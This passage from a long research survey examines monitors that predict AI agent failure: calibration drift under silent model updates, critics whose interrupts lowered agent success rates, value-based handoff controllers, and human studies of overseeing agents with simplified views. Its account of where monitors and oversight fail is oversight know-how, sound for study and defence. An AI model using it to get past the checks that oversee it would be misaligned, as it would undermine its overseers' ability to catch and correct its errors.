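The 34.46% saving in tokens on the SWE-bench Lite test runs came with a false-positive rate of 13.64% (3 of 22 successes), compared with 2.94% (1 of 34) on the training runs. The increase could be due to chance, because there were so few successes, or to overfitting.

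The proof assumes exchangeability within each class, meaning that past and future successes are statistically interchangeable, as are past and future failures. This assumption allows runs to depend on one another and the failure rate to change. If next month's tasks are harder but successful runs still look like past successes, the limit on false stops still applies. It no longer applies if successful runs start to look different, for example because an updated agent reads for longer before it edits, which is the kind of change that an overseer with a new agent is worried about.

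Chen and colleagues also assume that leaving out one training run would seldom change the monitor's behaviour much. A computer-checked proof shows that their limits follow from the assumptions, but the limits are loose with so little data. The most favourable case is a perfectly stable monitor and an unlimited supply of interchangeable runs. Even then, with 34 successful training runs, the paper's simplified formula allows a false-stop rate of about 36% at 95% confidence, plus an allowance for the betting itself. An exact calculation might lower this somewhat.

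The proof can replace a separate calibration set, but not external validation or an impact analysis. Developers normally calibrate a threshold on runs they did not use to learn the rules, but splitting 34 successes between the two tasks would leave few for either.

### Testing old calibration on a small new sample

An overseer can check whether calibration carries over to a new agent by collecting some of that agent's outcomes. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) developed such a test for language models that grade other models' answers. They first use one model's answers to learn how to predict an expensive grader's grades from a cheap grader's, which are often biased. For each new model, they then get expensive grades for a sample of answers (they recommend about 50 to 200) and subtract the predicted grade from each. If the average difference is small enough to be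 due to chance, they keep the old calibration. Otherwise they recalibrate or stop reporting absolute scores for that model.

The calibration was learned from Llama 3.3 70B's answers to 4,961 prompts and tested on four other configurations. It carried over to a second run of the same model, to the same model with a different system prompt and to the larger Llama 3.1 405B. It failed for a configuration told to give unhelpful answers, whose predicted scores were too high by an average of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, although it still correctly ranked last. The prompts were the same throughout, so an overseer who only checked whether the tasks had changed would have missed the problem.

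That failure was easy to catch, and the expensive grades came from another language model, GPT-5, not people. A more realistic failure appeared when GPT-4o mini graded its own code. The test detected the average residual of −0.065.

The calculation is the same for failure predictors, although Landesberg and Narayan did not apply the test to them. Suppose overseers let 100 GPT-5 mini runs finish, all of which Cao's predictor rated very likely to succeed. The average prediction is 0.97 and about 78 runs succeed, so the average residual is about −0.19. Its standard error is √(0.78 × 0.22 / 100) = 0.041, so the residual is more than four standard errors from zero. A hundred outcomes would be more than enough to show that the old calibration is unsafe for this agent.

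Failure predictions take more work to validate because they are rarer. Cao's predictor gave confident failure predictions in only 41 of about 500 Claude Opus 4.6 runs, so an overseer would need around 1,200 runs to collect 100 of them. Those runs also have to continue after the prediction so that the overseer can see whether they fail.

A pass is weaker evidence than a fail. If about 20% of runs fail, a sample of 50 measures the failure rate to within about 11 percentage points, so the predictor could still pass with a large error. Narrowing the margin to 5 points takes about 250 runs. The overseer should decide how large an error would matter before choosing the sample size.

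Errors can also cancel out and leave an average residual of zero. The surrogate described earlier, which predicted risks of 5% and 60% when the true rates were 10% and 40%, would pass because its average was right. Landesberg and Narayan suggest dividing the scores into tenths and checking the residuals in each, which catches such errors but needs a larger sample.

### Updates as a form of calibration drift

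An update can upset a surrogate's calibration without the overseer knowing, because the model's name may stay the same. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) report in *Silent Updates* that DeepSeek has offered a model called "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 while replacing the underlying model several times. They examined the public documents of nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offer dated or numbered versions, but only two publish a central list of which version each general name currently refers to. None publishes enough information for an outsider to confirm that the model the company is serving is the one it evaluated. The companies can also change system prompts, safety filters or request routing without changing the model.

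Abraham and Bucknall measured only disclosure. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for actual changes in behaviour by sending models a single letter, "x", and recording the log-probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the method compares averages. For example, if ten requests last week gave averages of −0.20, −2.10 and −4.00 for three tokens, and ten requests today give −0.22, −2.40 and −3.90, the average absolute difference is (0.02 + 0.30 + 0.10) / 3 = 0.14. The researchers then shuffle the 20 replies into two random groups many times. If the shuffled groups rarely differ by 0.14 or more, the model has probably changed.

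In tests on models the researchers had altered themselves, this method could detect a single step of further training. Checking one model every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents at GPT-4.1 prices. The researchers monitored 189 model services from ten providers hourly for more than four months and found 2.2 likely changes per service per year at Fireworks, 1.3 at Azure and 0.8 at Chutes.

The method can't show whether a change matters. New hardware can shift the probabilities without affecting how an agent does its work, and nobody outside the providers knows which of the detected changes were real updates. An overseer who tested every hour at the usual 5% significance level would also get about one false alarm a day, so hourly testing needs a much stricter threshold. Only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, revealed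 log-probabilities.

Two measurements from 2026 concern behaviour directly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes how Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a sharper change in a dated version of GPT-4o, which was supposed to stay fixed. The researchers used it to evaluate agents that adapt to feedback. The effect they were studying averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. They blame an unannounced update, but the provider hasn't confirmed one, and a fault in the test could also produce exactly zero every time.

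Updates may also remove some of the evidence that surrogates use. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that newer frontier models are harder to monitor.

### When to validate again

Regulators offer little guidance on when a changed model should be evaluated again. Abraham and Bucknall note that rules for AI providers often refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without defining them. They propose that a change should be disclosed, or the model re-evaluated, when its capabilities change, its behaviour drifts, or one of the system's components changes. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends that companies using a model block each update until it has passed their own safety and performance tests. This works only if they can keep using the old version in the meantime, and it doesn't protect them from updates the provider doesn't announce.

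*RADE* (2026) suggests measuring drift in behaviour by keeping a fixed set of test requests and calculating the share on which two versions of an agent produce different types of outcome, such as answering or handing over to a person. If the type of outcome changes on 30 of 200 requests, the share is 0.15.

An overseer has to compare that figure with how often two runs of the same version differ. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites rates of 2.8% and 7.0% for older GPT models that researchers asked the same questions twice. The rate can be much higher for agents. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving each task, two attempts by the same version will have different outcomes half the time. Before an update arrives, the overseer should run the old version twice on the saved tasks to measure how often its outcomes differ.

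Even a large change in the agent's behaviour doesn't prove that the surrogate has stopped working, because its predictions may have changed to match. A small change doesn't prove that it still works either, if the change affects the few conditions its rules depend on. These checks can show when to collect a labelled sample, but they can't replace one. A reasonable policy, which no study has yet tested, would be:

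| What happens | What the overseer does |
|---|---|
| The developer announces a new model version, or somebody changes the tools or system prompt | Records the surrogate's alarms without acting on them until a labelled sample passes |
| Log-probabilities shift, or saved tasks change outcome more often than repeat runs do | Collects a labelled sample, even if nobody has announced an update |
| Predicted and observed failure rates differ, but the surrogate still ranks attempts at the same task well | Recalibrates it and tests it on new runs |
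| The surrogate no longer ranks attempts at the same task better than chance | Stops using it to judge individual runs and derives a new one |
| The agent starts a new type of task | Validates the surrogate on those tasks, even if the agent hasn't changed |

Companies' terms of service can also hinder revalidation. Six of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall studied restrict benchmarking, or prohibit competitive uses in ways that could discourage independent testing. An overseer who depends on one of these companies may need written permission to keep checking that a surrogate still works.

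## Accurate failure predictors that made agents worse

A surrogate can pass all these checks and still do harm once an overseer acts on it. The Canadian CT Head Rule was accurate but did not reduce scanning, and van Amsterdam and colleagues showed that a medical model can rank patients well and still harm them when it is used. Experiments in 2026 showed that accurate failure predictors can also make AI agents perform worse.

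### A critic that interrupted correct answers

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to predict from an agent's latest step whether the agent would fail its task. They call this surrogate a critic. Its AUROC was 0.94 on 1,372 samples from tasks that were not in its training data.

They then let the critic interrupt three agents whenever it put the probability of failure above 0.6, up to three times per task. One kind of intervention, rollback, undid the agent's latest action and let it try again. The other let the action stand but warned the agent that it might lead to failure. The researchers tried both kinds with the critic's raw probabilities and with recalibrated ones, making four versions.

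The agents worked on 100 HotPotQA questions, which require facts from several documents; 30 harder research questions from GAIA; and 202 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. The critic's training data included no ALFWorld runs. The table gives each agent's success rate without the critic, followed by the range across the four versions.

| Agent | HotPotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
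| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 49.7–54.7% | 18.9% → 8.9–14.5% | 5.8% → 6.9–8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 66.7–70.3% | 34.4% → 23.3–31.1% | 14.7% → 13.4–15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 34.7–38.5% | 46.7% → 12.2–16.7% | 16.1% → 15.3–16.6% |

No version helped any agent on HotPotQA or GAIA. Even with the least harmful one, MiniMax lost about 26 percentage points on HotPotQA and 30 on GAIA. The best result was a 2.8-point gain for Qwen on ALFWorld, from warnings based on the raw probabilities (p = 0.014). This evidence is borderline because the usual correction for testing four versions requires a p-value of 0.0125 or less, unless the published figure is already corrected.

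Vasudev and colleagues traced the losses to interventions in the first two steps, on tasks where the agent already had the right answer. One question asked which star of "Roseanne" appears in "Scream 2". The agent immediately identified Laurie Metcalf, but the critic raised an alarm, so the agent started searching. The search set off another alarm, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. With the critic switched on, the share of HotPotQA questions that MiniMax never answered rose from 3% to 46%.

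The critic was also much less selective in use than one would expect from an AUROC of 0.94. In one set of 100 HotPotQA tasks, it interrupted Qwen at least three times on 78 of them. Qwen had solved 58 of the 100 without the critic, so the critic must have interrupted it on at least 36 of those 58, a false alarm rate of at least 62%. Random interruptions at the same frequency gave a success rate of 49%, compared with 51% with the critic and 57% with no interruptions. Raising the critic's threshold to 0.7 increased the success rate to 54%, the best result from the six thresholds tried.

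Better failure prediction alone would not have helped much. Vasudev and colleagues estimated that interrupting only the HotPotQA tasks the agent was going to fail would raise success by just 4 to 8 points. Running each task twice and keeping the better answer would add 7 to 11 points, but this requires knowing which answer is better. When only one of the two attempts had succeeded, the critic picked the right one in 7 of 11 cases for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen.

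### When recoveries outnumber disruptions

An intervention can rescue a run that would have failed (a recovery) or ruin one that would have succeeded (a disruption). Suppose a team runs the same tasks with and without the intervention. Let p be the share of tasks that fail without it, r the share of those failures that it turns into successes, and d the share of the original successes that it turns into failures. Then

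change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

The change is positive when p·r is greater than (1 − p)·d. Moving the terms in p to one side gives p·(r + d) > d, so the intervention helps only if

p > d / (r + d)

Without the critic, Qwen failed 42 of the 100 HotPotQA tasks above. The critic's interventions recovered 7 of these failures and disrupted 11 of the 58 successes, so r is 0.17, d is 0.19 and the threshold is 0.53. The failure rate of 0.42 is below the threshold, and the success rate fell by 4 points.

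The rule also implies that an intervention can become harmful when the agent improves. If r is 0.3 and d is 0.1, the threshold is 0.25. For an agent that fails 40% of its tasks, the intervention raises the success rate by 6 percentage points. If an update cuts the failure rate to 15% and leaves r and d the same, the intervention lowers the success rate by 4 points, even if the surrogate's sensitivity and specificity have not changed.

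When p, r and d all come from the same runs, though, the rule adds nothing to a direct count, because the failure rate exceeds the threshold exactly when recoveries outnumber disruptions. The rule is predictive only if r and d carry over to new tasks.

Some of the published recovery and disruption rates are hard to reconcile with the success rates. For HotPotQA and GAIA combined, Vasudev and colleagues list 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions for GLM, which would be a large gain, yet GLM's success rate never rose on either benchmark. The success rates are safer to rely on because the researchers also report them for each repetition.

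### What a 50-task pilot can settle

Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating the three rates in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, and switching the intervention on only if p exceeds the threshold by a safety margin. Their own pilot used Qwen on 50 ALFWorld tasks and found p = 0.89, r = 0.12 and d = 0.56. The threshold is 0.56 / 0.68 = 0.82, so the rule favours intervening, and the predicted gain is

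0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.107 − 0.062 = 0.045

or about 4.5 points.

The evidence behind that figure is thin. The published rates match 150 runs, three for each task, in which the intervention recovered 16 of 134 failures and disrupted 9 of 16 successes. If the intervention made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 9 would still occur about 23% of the time.

The disruption rate is the weakest of the three estimates because it depends on only 16 successful runs. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that the usual normal-theory and bootstrap intervals are too narrow for samples this small, and recommended Wilson or Bayesian intervals. The 95% Wilson interval is 33% to 77% for the disruption rate (9 out of 16) and about 7% to 19% for the recovery rate. If the true disruption rate were 77% and the true recovery rate about 7%, the threshold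 would be 0.91, and under the rule the team would not intervene. If the team had run each task only once, it would have had about five successes, and three disruptions out of five would give an interval of 23% to 88%.

Some recoveries and disruptions would also happen without the intervention. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. The success rate of an unchanged agent varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst runs. Setting the temperature to 0, which is supposed to make a language model's output repeatable, did not remove the variation. On one task, two runs at temperature 0 were identical for the first 93 tokens, then differed in a few words, and one failed while the other succeeded.

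Chance variation between runs can greatly distort r and d. If an agent has a 10% chance of solving every task, a second run with no intervention will, on average, "recover" 10% of the first run's failures and "disrupt" 90% of its successes. The numbers of recovered and disrupted tasks cancel out on average, so the net change is still a fair estimate, but neither rate measures the intervention's effect. A pilot should also run the unchanged agent twice to show how many outcomes flip by chance.

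Chance flips are one reason r and d may not carry over to other tasks. In the full ALFWorld test, Qwen failed 94% of tasks instead of 89%. With a 94% failure rate and the pilot's r and d, the formula predicts a gain of 8 points. Rollback did help, as predicted, but by only 2.1 points with the raw probabilities and 1.1 with the recalibrated ones.

A pilot of this size is much better at detecting large losses than small benefits. MiniMax's loss of 26 points on HotPotQA would show up as a net loss of 13 tasks in 50, which is very unlikely to be chance. Confirming a small benefit takes far more runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a 2-point improvement on their 500 tasks takes about nine complete runs with the change and nine without it.

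### The same alarms with a better response

Disruptions are less of a problem if the agent can recover from a false alarm. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, built a monitor for coding agents and compared two ways of restarting the agent after the same alarms. In a cold restart, the agent gets nothing from the stopped attempt. In the other, it can inspect the code edits from that attempt and apply them if they look useful, but it does not see the old reasoning, which might lead it into the same mistake.

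The researchers set the monitor to stop about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded. Their figures imply that, for every 1,000 runs by Qwen3.6-27B, it stopped 228 that would have failed and 160 that would have succeeded.

| Response to the alarm | Failures recovered | Successes lost | Success rate | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | – | 66.6% | – |
| Cold restart | 46 | 44 | 66.8% | 18% |
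| Restart with the old edits available | 66 | 14 | 71.8% | 44% |

The predictions were the same in both restart conditions, so their accuracy can't explain the difference in results. Keeping the edits helped the agent recover more failures, but its larger effect was to reduce lost successes by 30. Wang and colleagues tested only 100 tasks, five times each, so the exact gain is uncertain.

The same study also tested SWE-PRM, an existing system in which a stronger model sends the agent written advice during the run. It raised the success rate of a weaker agent, Qwen3.5-9B, from 48.2% to 52.4%, but lowered that of the stronger Qwen3.6-27B from 66.6% to 63.4%. A stronger agent has more successes to disrupt, and it may have less to gain from advice.

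Another approach is to train the monitor to recognise when an intervention would help. In *Learning When and How to Intervene*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 read complete recorded runs and judge, at selected steps, whether intervening would have improved the agent's chance of finishing. They then trained small models to make the same judgement without seeing the later steps. The trained model checks each action before the agent carries it out, and can allow it, send it back with advice, or pause the run to ask a person.

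With the larger of these models, Qwen3-Coder solved 22 of 50 coding tasks, up from 15. The interventions rescued eight runs and ruined one. SWE-PRM, running on the same small model, intervened more often but rescued one run and ruined six. The result is promising but fragile, because when Zhao and colleagues turned on a cache meant only to save computation, a few of the monitor's decisions changed and the number of solved tasks fell from 22 to 18. The training labels are also GPT-5.5's opinions about what would have helped, since each recorded run shows only what happened after the action the agent took.

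### Why equal risk can call for different actions

*Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a failure probability gives an overseer only part of the information they need, because it estimates how likely the agent is to fail if it continues but not what will happen if somebody steps in.

Suppose two runs each have an 82% chance of failing. The overseer can let the agent continue, hand the task to an expert, or quit. A success is worth 1, a failure −1 and quitting 0, and a handoff costs 0.05. In run A the agent is merely lost, and the expert would succeed 90% of the time. In run B the agent has broken something that nobody can easily repair, and the expert would succeed only 20% of the time. (The success rates are invented.)

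| Action | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.18 − 0.82 = −0.64 | 0.18 − 0.82 = −0.64 |
| Hand off | 0.90 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.75 | 0.20 − 0.80 − 0.05 = −0.65 |
| Quit | 0 | 0 |

The overseer should hand off run A and quit run B, but a rule based only on the failure probability has to treat them the same. Zhang and colleagues call the expected result of stepping in the intervention value. If the only options are continuing and stepping in, the overseer should step in whenever the intervention value is higher than the value of continuing.

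Recalibration can't separate two runs with the same score, because it replaces both scores with the same, more accurate probability. The usual methods also keep runs in the same order, so thresholds can pick out only the same sets of runs as before. When Zhang and colleagues recalibrated the agent's stated confidence in their ALFWorld data, its calibration error fell from 0.463 to 0.006, but decisions did not improve at all once they had chosen the best thresholds on validation data. Among cases with a failure score above 0.7, the best action was to hand off in 46% and to quit in 48%, and the two kinds were mixed together all along the scale.

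### Replaying a run from the same point

An ordinary trace records the result of only one action at each step. To find out what the other actions would have led to, Zhang and colleagues replayed an agent's recorded actions up to a chosen point and checked that every step matched the original. From that point, they let the agent continue in one copy of the run and handed over to an expert in another. They didn't need to run a copy for quitting, because its value is always 0. They call this method prefix branching, where the prefix is the part of the run before the decision.

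The researchers used the results to train surrogates that use only the prefix. All the surrogates had the same 26 inputs and the same type of model. The five that predicted a single quantity also shared one method for choosing thresholds, so they differed only in their training label. The one that predicted two values needed a different decision rule. They scored each surrogate by its regret, the value of the best action in hindsight minus the value of the action chosen. A success and a failure differ by about 2 on this scale.

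| What the surrogate learned to predict | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent fails if it continues | 0.51 |
| Value of continuing | 0.45 |
| Whether the expert succeeds | 0.12 |
| Value of the handoff minus value of continuing | 0.15 |
| Value of the handoff | 0.09 |
| Value of the handoff and value of continuing, separately | 0.07 |

Changing the label from failure to the value of the handoff reduced regret from 0.51 to 0.09. Everything else stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that the failure surrogate's main fault was what it had learned to predict. Random variation between runs doesn't explain the difference. When Zhang and colleagues repeated both branches five times for 72 of the test cases, the best action was different in only three, and the advantage of their main controller over failure-based decisions hardly changed.

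The expert in this test was the simulation's own planner, which is unusually capable. When the researchers limited the planner to two steps before the run ended, predicting the value of the handoff alone gave a regret of 0.32, worse than the 0.23 from predicting failure. Predicting both values gave 0.11. The two-step test was small, but it suggests that an overseer should estimate the value of every available action, especially when the intervention is weak.

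In a second set of ALFWorld cases, spread over the whole length of each run, the simple baseline of always handing off did slightly better than failure-based decisions. Handing off was the best action in 78% of these cases. Always handing off had a regret of 0.26, compared with 0.29 for failure-based decisions and 0.09 for a controller trained on the branched outcomes.

### The online test

In these replays, the surrogate made one decision about a recorded run, but in live use it decides in a closed loop, after every step. Zhang and colleagues therefore froze their controllers and tested them on 300 new ALFWorld tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over after a handoff.

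| Policy | Handoffs | Success | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always continue | 0% | 24% | −0.72 |
| Always hand off | 100% | 40% | −0.39 |
| Decide by failure risk | 48% | 37% | −0.15 |
| Decide by predicted value of each action | 35% | 45% | 0.02 |
| Quit at the first decision | 0% | 0% | −0.01 |

The controller trained on intervention outcomes handed off less often than the failure-based one and solved about 23 more tasks. Its average value was higher in all six groups of 50 tasks. The published interval for that advantage, 0.153 to 0.176, is probably too narrow because Zhang and colleagues bootstrapped only six differences. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals are unreliable in small samples.

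The last row of the table makes the result less impressive. A failure lowers the score as much as a success raises it, so giving up on every task immediately would have scored almost as well as using the best controller. The test also can't separate the benefit of better handoffs from that of quitting hopeless runs sooner.

Gains were much smaller on other benchmarks. On ScienceWorld, another text simulation, the controller reduced regret from 0.245 to 0.169. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it went from 0.423 to 0.394, and on HotpotQA from 0.436 to 0.417, which could be chance. On those last two, intervening only meant having the same model work out its answer again with a tool. Even perfectly timed interventions help little if they rarely change the outcome.

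### What replay adds to a medical trial

With replay, researchers can observe both actions on the same case, so differences between cases don't obscure the effect. Medical trials have to compare different patients because a hospital can't return a treated patient to their earlier condition and see what happens without the treatment.

Collecting the second branch roughly doubled the time Zhang and colleagues spent running agents beyond each decision point. In a separate test with four possible actions, collecting only a quarter of the extra branches, chosen where predictions were least certain, gave 92% of the benefit of collecting them all.

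Replay works only if researchers can restore the agent's environment exactly. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) points out that the text of a trace is not enough when the environment has hidden state, actions are irreversible or outside services change. Researchers then need the random seeds and snapshots of the environment. Restoring the environment is fairly easy for a coding agent in an isolated container, but harder for an agent that has emailed a customer. A team could replay that agent's run against a simulated customer, but real customers might behave differently.

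Even after an exact replay, an agent may behave differently from one run to the next. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) uses the method on search agents, deleting one of ten retrieved documents and rerunning the agent from that step. It attributes every later difference to the missing document. Bjarnason and colleagues' results suggest that some of those differences would appear even without the deletion, so each branch needs to be run more than once, as in Zhang and colleagues' check.

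If runs can't be replayed, the overseer can still ignore a random share of the alarms, but this takes many more runs. If the overseer ignores half the alarms, an 80% chance (the usual standard) of detecting a rise in the success rate from 60% to 65% requires about 1,500 runs where the alarm is ignored and 1,500 where it is acted on. Ignoring alarms may also be unacceptable if the agent's mistakes are dangerous.

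Replay also doesn't replace a test in live use. Of these studies, Zhang and colleagues' 300-task experiment comes closest to an impact analysis of a surrogate trained on intervention outcomes, but it is narrow by the medical standard. It covers two small base agents, one stronger model for handoffs and one simulated environment.

### What accurate prediction is still good for

A failure probability is enough to decide when to intervene if the intervention always works. Zhang and colleagues tested this case on GSM8K by replacing the second attempt with the correct answer. They scored a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as −0.5, and subtracted 0.1 for intervening. Intervening therefore always scores 0.9, while continuing scores 1 − 1.5p on average, where p is the probability of failure. The overseer should intervene whenever p is above 1/15, or about 7%. Some real interventions come close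 to this, such as passing a routine form to an experienced clerk. The overseer can use the 7% threshold directly only if the probability is well calibrated.

Accurate predictions can also save money when the overseer stops bad runs. Wang and colleagues trained their monitor on runs by Qwen3.6-27B and used it on that agent and three others, adjusting only its calibration and thresholds. When set to stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, the monitor saved 14.6% to 20.4% of the tokens, compared with 10% to 12% for a rule based only on the length of the run. For Qwen3.6-27B, it saved a fifth of the tokens but stopped about 3 runs in every 100 that would have solved their task. Whether that is a good trade depends on the value of a solved task, which the AUROC does not measure.

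## People who oversee with a simplified model

An automatic overseer acts on every alarm, but a person can read the trace and decide that the surrogate is wrong. This is a large part of the case for making surrogates readable, and it holds only if people oversee better with a readable surrogate. Such a surrogate might help someone predict what the agent will do, catch more of the agent's errors, or rely on the surrogate only when it is right. Success at one of these doesn't guarantee the others. For example, an overseer may correctly predict that an agent will delete a folder without realising that somebody needs the folder.

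### A warning from apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants either saw its weights or saw it as a black box. The two models gave the same predictions for nearly every apartment, so the conditions differed mainly in presentation.

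The clear two-feature model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, so anyone could follow it. In the first experiment, participants guessed the model's prediction for each of twelve apartments, saw the real prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. People with the clear two-feature model guessed its predictions best, but they followed those predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs. On average, everyone would have estimated prices more accurately by copying the model.

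The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the model's prediction, which was far too much for such a small apartment. People who could see the model's weights had the information they needed to spot the mistake, but their estimates stayed closer to the inflated prediction than those of people who couldn't see the weights. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to the national level, had the same result.

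The difference disappeared in the third experiment, in which participants estimated every price before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, except among people who saw a message pointing out the odd combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights distracted people from the apartment. If so, an overseer should probably judge a run before seeing the surrogate's output, and the software should flag runs unlike those used to build the surrogate.

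The participants were members of the public, not professionals, and they were judging a price predictor instead of a copy of an agent. But the same thing could easily happen with Chen and colleagues' seven rules, because someone who can check that a rule holds may still not notice that the rule was never meant for that run.

### Predicting the model

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested whether five kinds of explanation helped 32 students predict neural networks' answers. One network judged whether film reviews were favourable, and another whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The students studied examples of a network's answers and predicted its answers to new cases. They then saw the same examples with explanations and predicted again. In a second test, they saw an explanation for one input and predicted the network's answer to an edited version of that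 input.

The researchers blocked several ways for students to score well without understanding the network. They never explained the test cases, because an explanation can reveal the answer. They also balanced cases the network got right with cases it got wrong, so that students couldn't succeed by giving the true answer. Tests on agents need a similar balance between successful and failed runs.

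LIME, which fits a simple linear model around a single input, raised students' prediction accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, from an average of 71%, but by only 1 point on film reviews. Prototypes, which show a similar known case, added 9.5 points on edited inputs. The 11-point and 9.5-point gains were the only significant results in 20 overlapping comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one. Students also predicted the same cases twice, so practice may explain part of the gains. Their ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped.

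Language models' explanations of their own answers have done little better. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people a model's answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and asked them to predict its answer to a variant, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car. Adding GPT-4's explanation raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4% and their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

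When Hong and Roth gave the same task to language models, explanations added about 15 points for a stronger model and 31 for a weaker one. The models worked with a wider set of explanations than the people did, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a developer who tested only on language models would greatly overestimate how much explanations help people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that language models can bypass the explanation when they make such predictions, which is another reason to test on people.

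The closest test of a readable surrogate comes from Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*. They fitted a decision tree to the behaviour of agents in a simulated search-and-rescue task. To explain an agent's action in a given situation, they had a language model put the tree's path to that action into ordinary English. Twenty-nine participants predicted an agent's next move, read an explanation, and predicted again.

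The odds of a correct prediction were 4.0 times as high with this explanation as with none, enough to take someone from being right 50% of the time to 80%. The odds were also 18.1 times as high as with a plain template that listed the same path rule by rule. The two ratios suggest that people did worse with the template than with no explanation. A developer who shows overseers the surrogate's actual rules because rules are readable may therefore be making the overseers' predictions worse.

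The favourable result has limits. The agents in this work followed simple hand-written strategies, which are far easier for a tree to copy than a language model's behaviour. Participants couldn't tell which explanations contained false statements. Their odds of predicting correctly were 14 times as high with the tree-based explanations as with others that a language model had written from samples of the agent's behaviour. Yet they had no clear preference between the two, so asking overseers which display they like is a poor way to choose one.

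In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), people answered questions about how several agents work together. They got 4.25 out of 6 right with a summary of the agents' coordination, but 3.1 with a separate graph of each agent's behaviour. The graphs closely resemble the state machines that researchers extract from agent traces. Each graph highlighted its agent's most likely sequence of tasks, which may not match what the agents do together.

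### Four questions about Ms. Pac-Man

In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) distilled game-playing agents into decision trees and tested one tree, for Ms. Pac-Man, on 50 people. Each participant worked out which action the tree would choose in four game states, then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

Qian and colleagues marked the answers against the tree's output, so a correct answer shows that the participant can follow a tree, not that they can predict the agent. Where the tree and the agent disagree, a participant who predicted the agent correctly would be marked wrong. No group worked without the tree, so the study can't show that the tree helped. The tree's inputs are numbered features that a neural network extracted from the screen, with no stated meaning, so the task amounts to comparing numbers with thresholds.

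The questions don't seem to match the published tree either. They supply values for features 2, 4 and 12, most of them in the thousands, but the tree starts by testing whether feature 13 is above 0.81. Either the participants saw a different tree or they weren't given the value they needed for the first step.

The trust rating is even harder to interpret. A 4 would be appropriate for a tree that nearly always matches the agent and too high for one that often doesn't. To show that trust is appropriate, the researchers would have to vary the tree's accuracy, or show people cases where it fails, and see whether trust changes to match. One rating of one tree shows only how much people trusted it. The study therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the method preserves human comprehension and trust.

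### Catching the agent's errors

Overseers need help spotting an agent's mistakes, especially when nothing visibly goes wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. On two tasks the agent's code was correct, on two it failed the automatic checks, and on two it contained a defect that the checks didn't detect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 such defects with a recorded outcome. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 79% of those they missed.

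That study had no surrogate, but passing checks had a similar effect to a surrogate that raises no alarm. An agent's plan can also have this effect. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites evidence that experienced developers treat the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do, which makes the plan an informal surrogate that nobody has validated.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a simplified view of an agent's run helps people find mistakes. The agent answered questions by browsing the web. In one study, 12 people judged its answers using three kinds of summary. They caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written account linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of what a correct answer required. Each kind of summary came with different questions,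 so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows the process without showing how well the agent carried out each step.

The researchers then combined the checklist with the full trace and tested this display against the standard one with 12 other people and a balanced set of questions. The counts in the table are calculated from their published averages.

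| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
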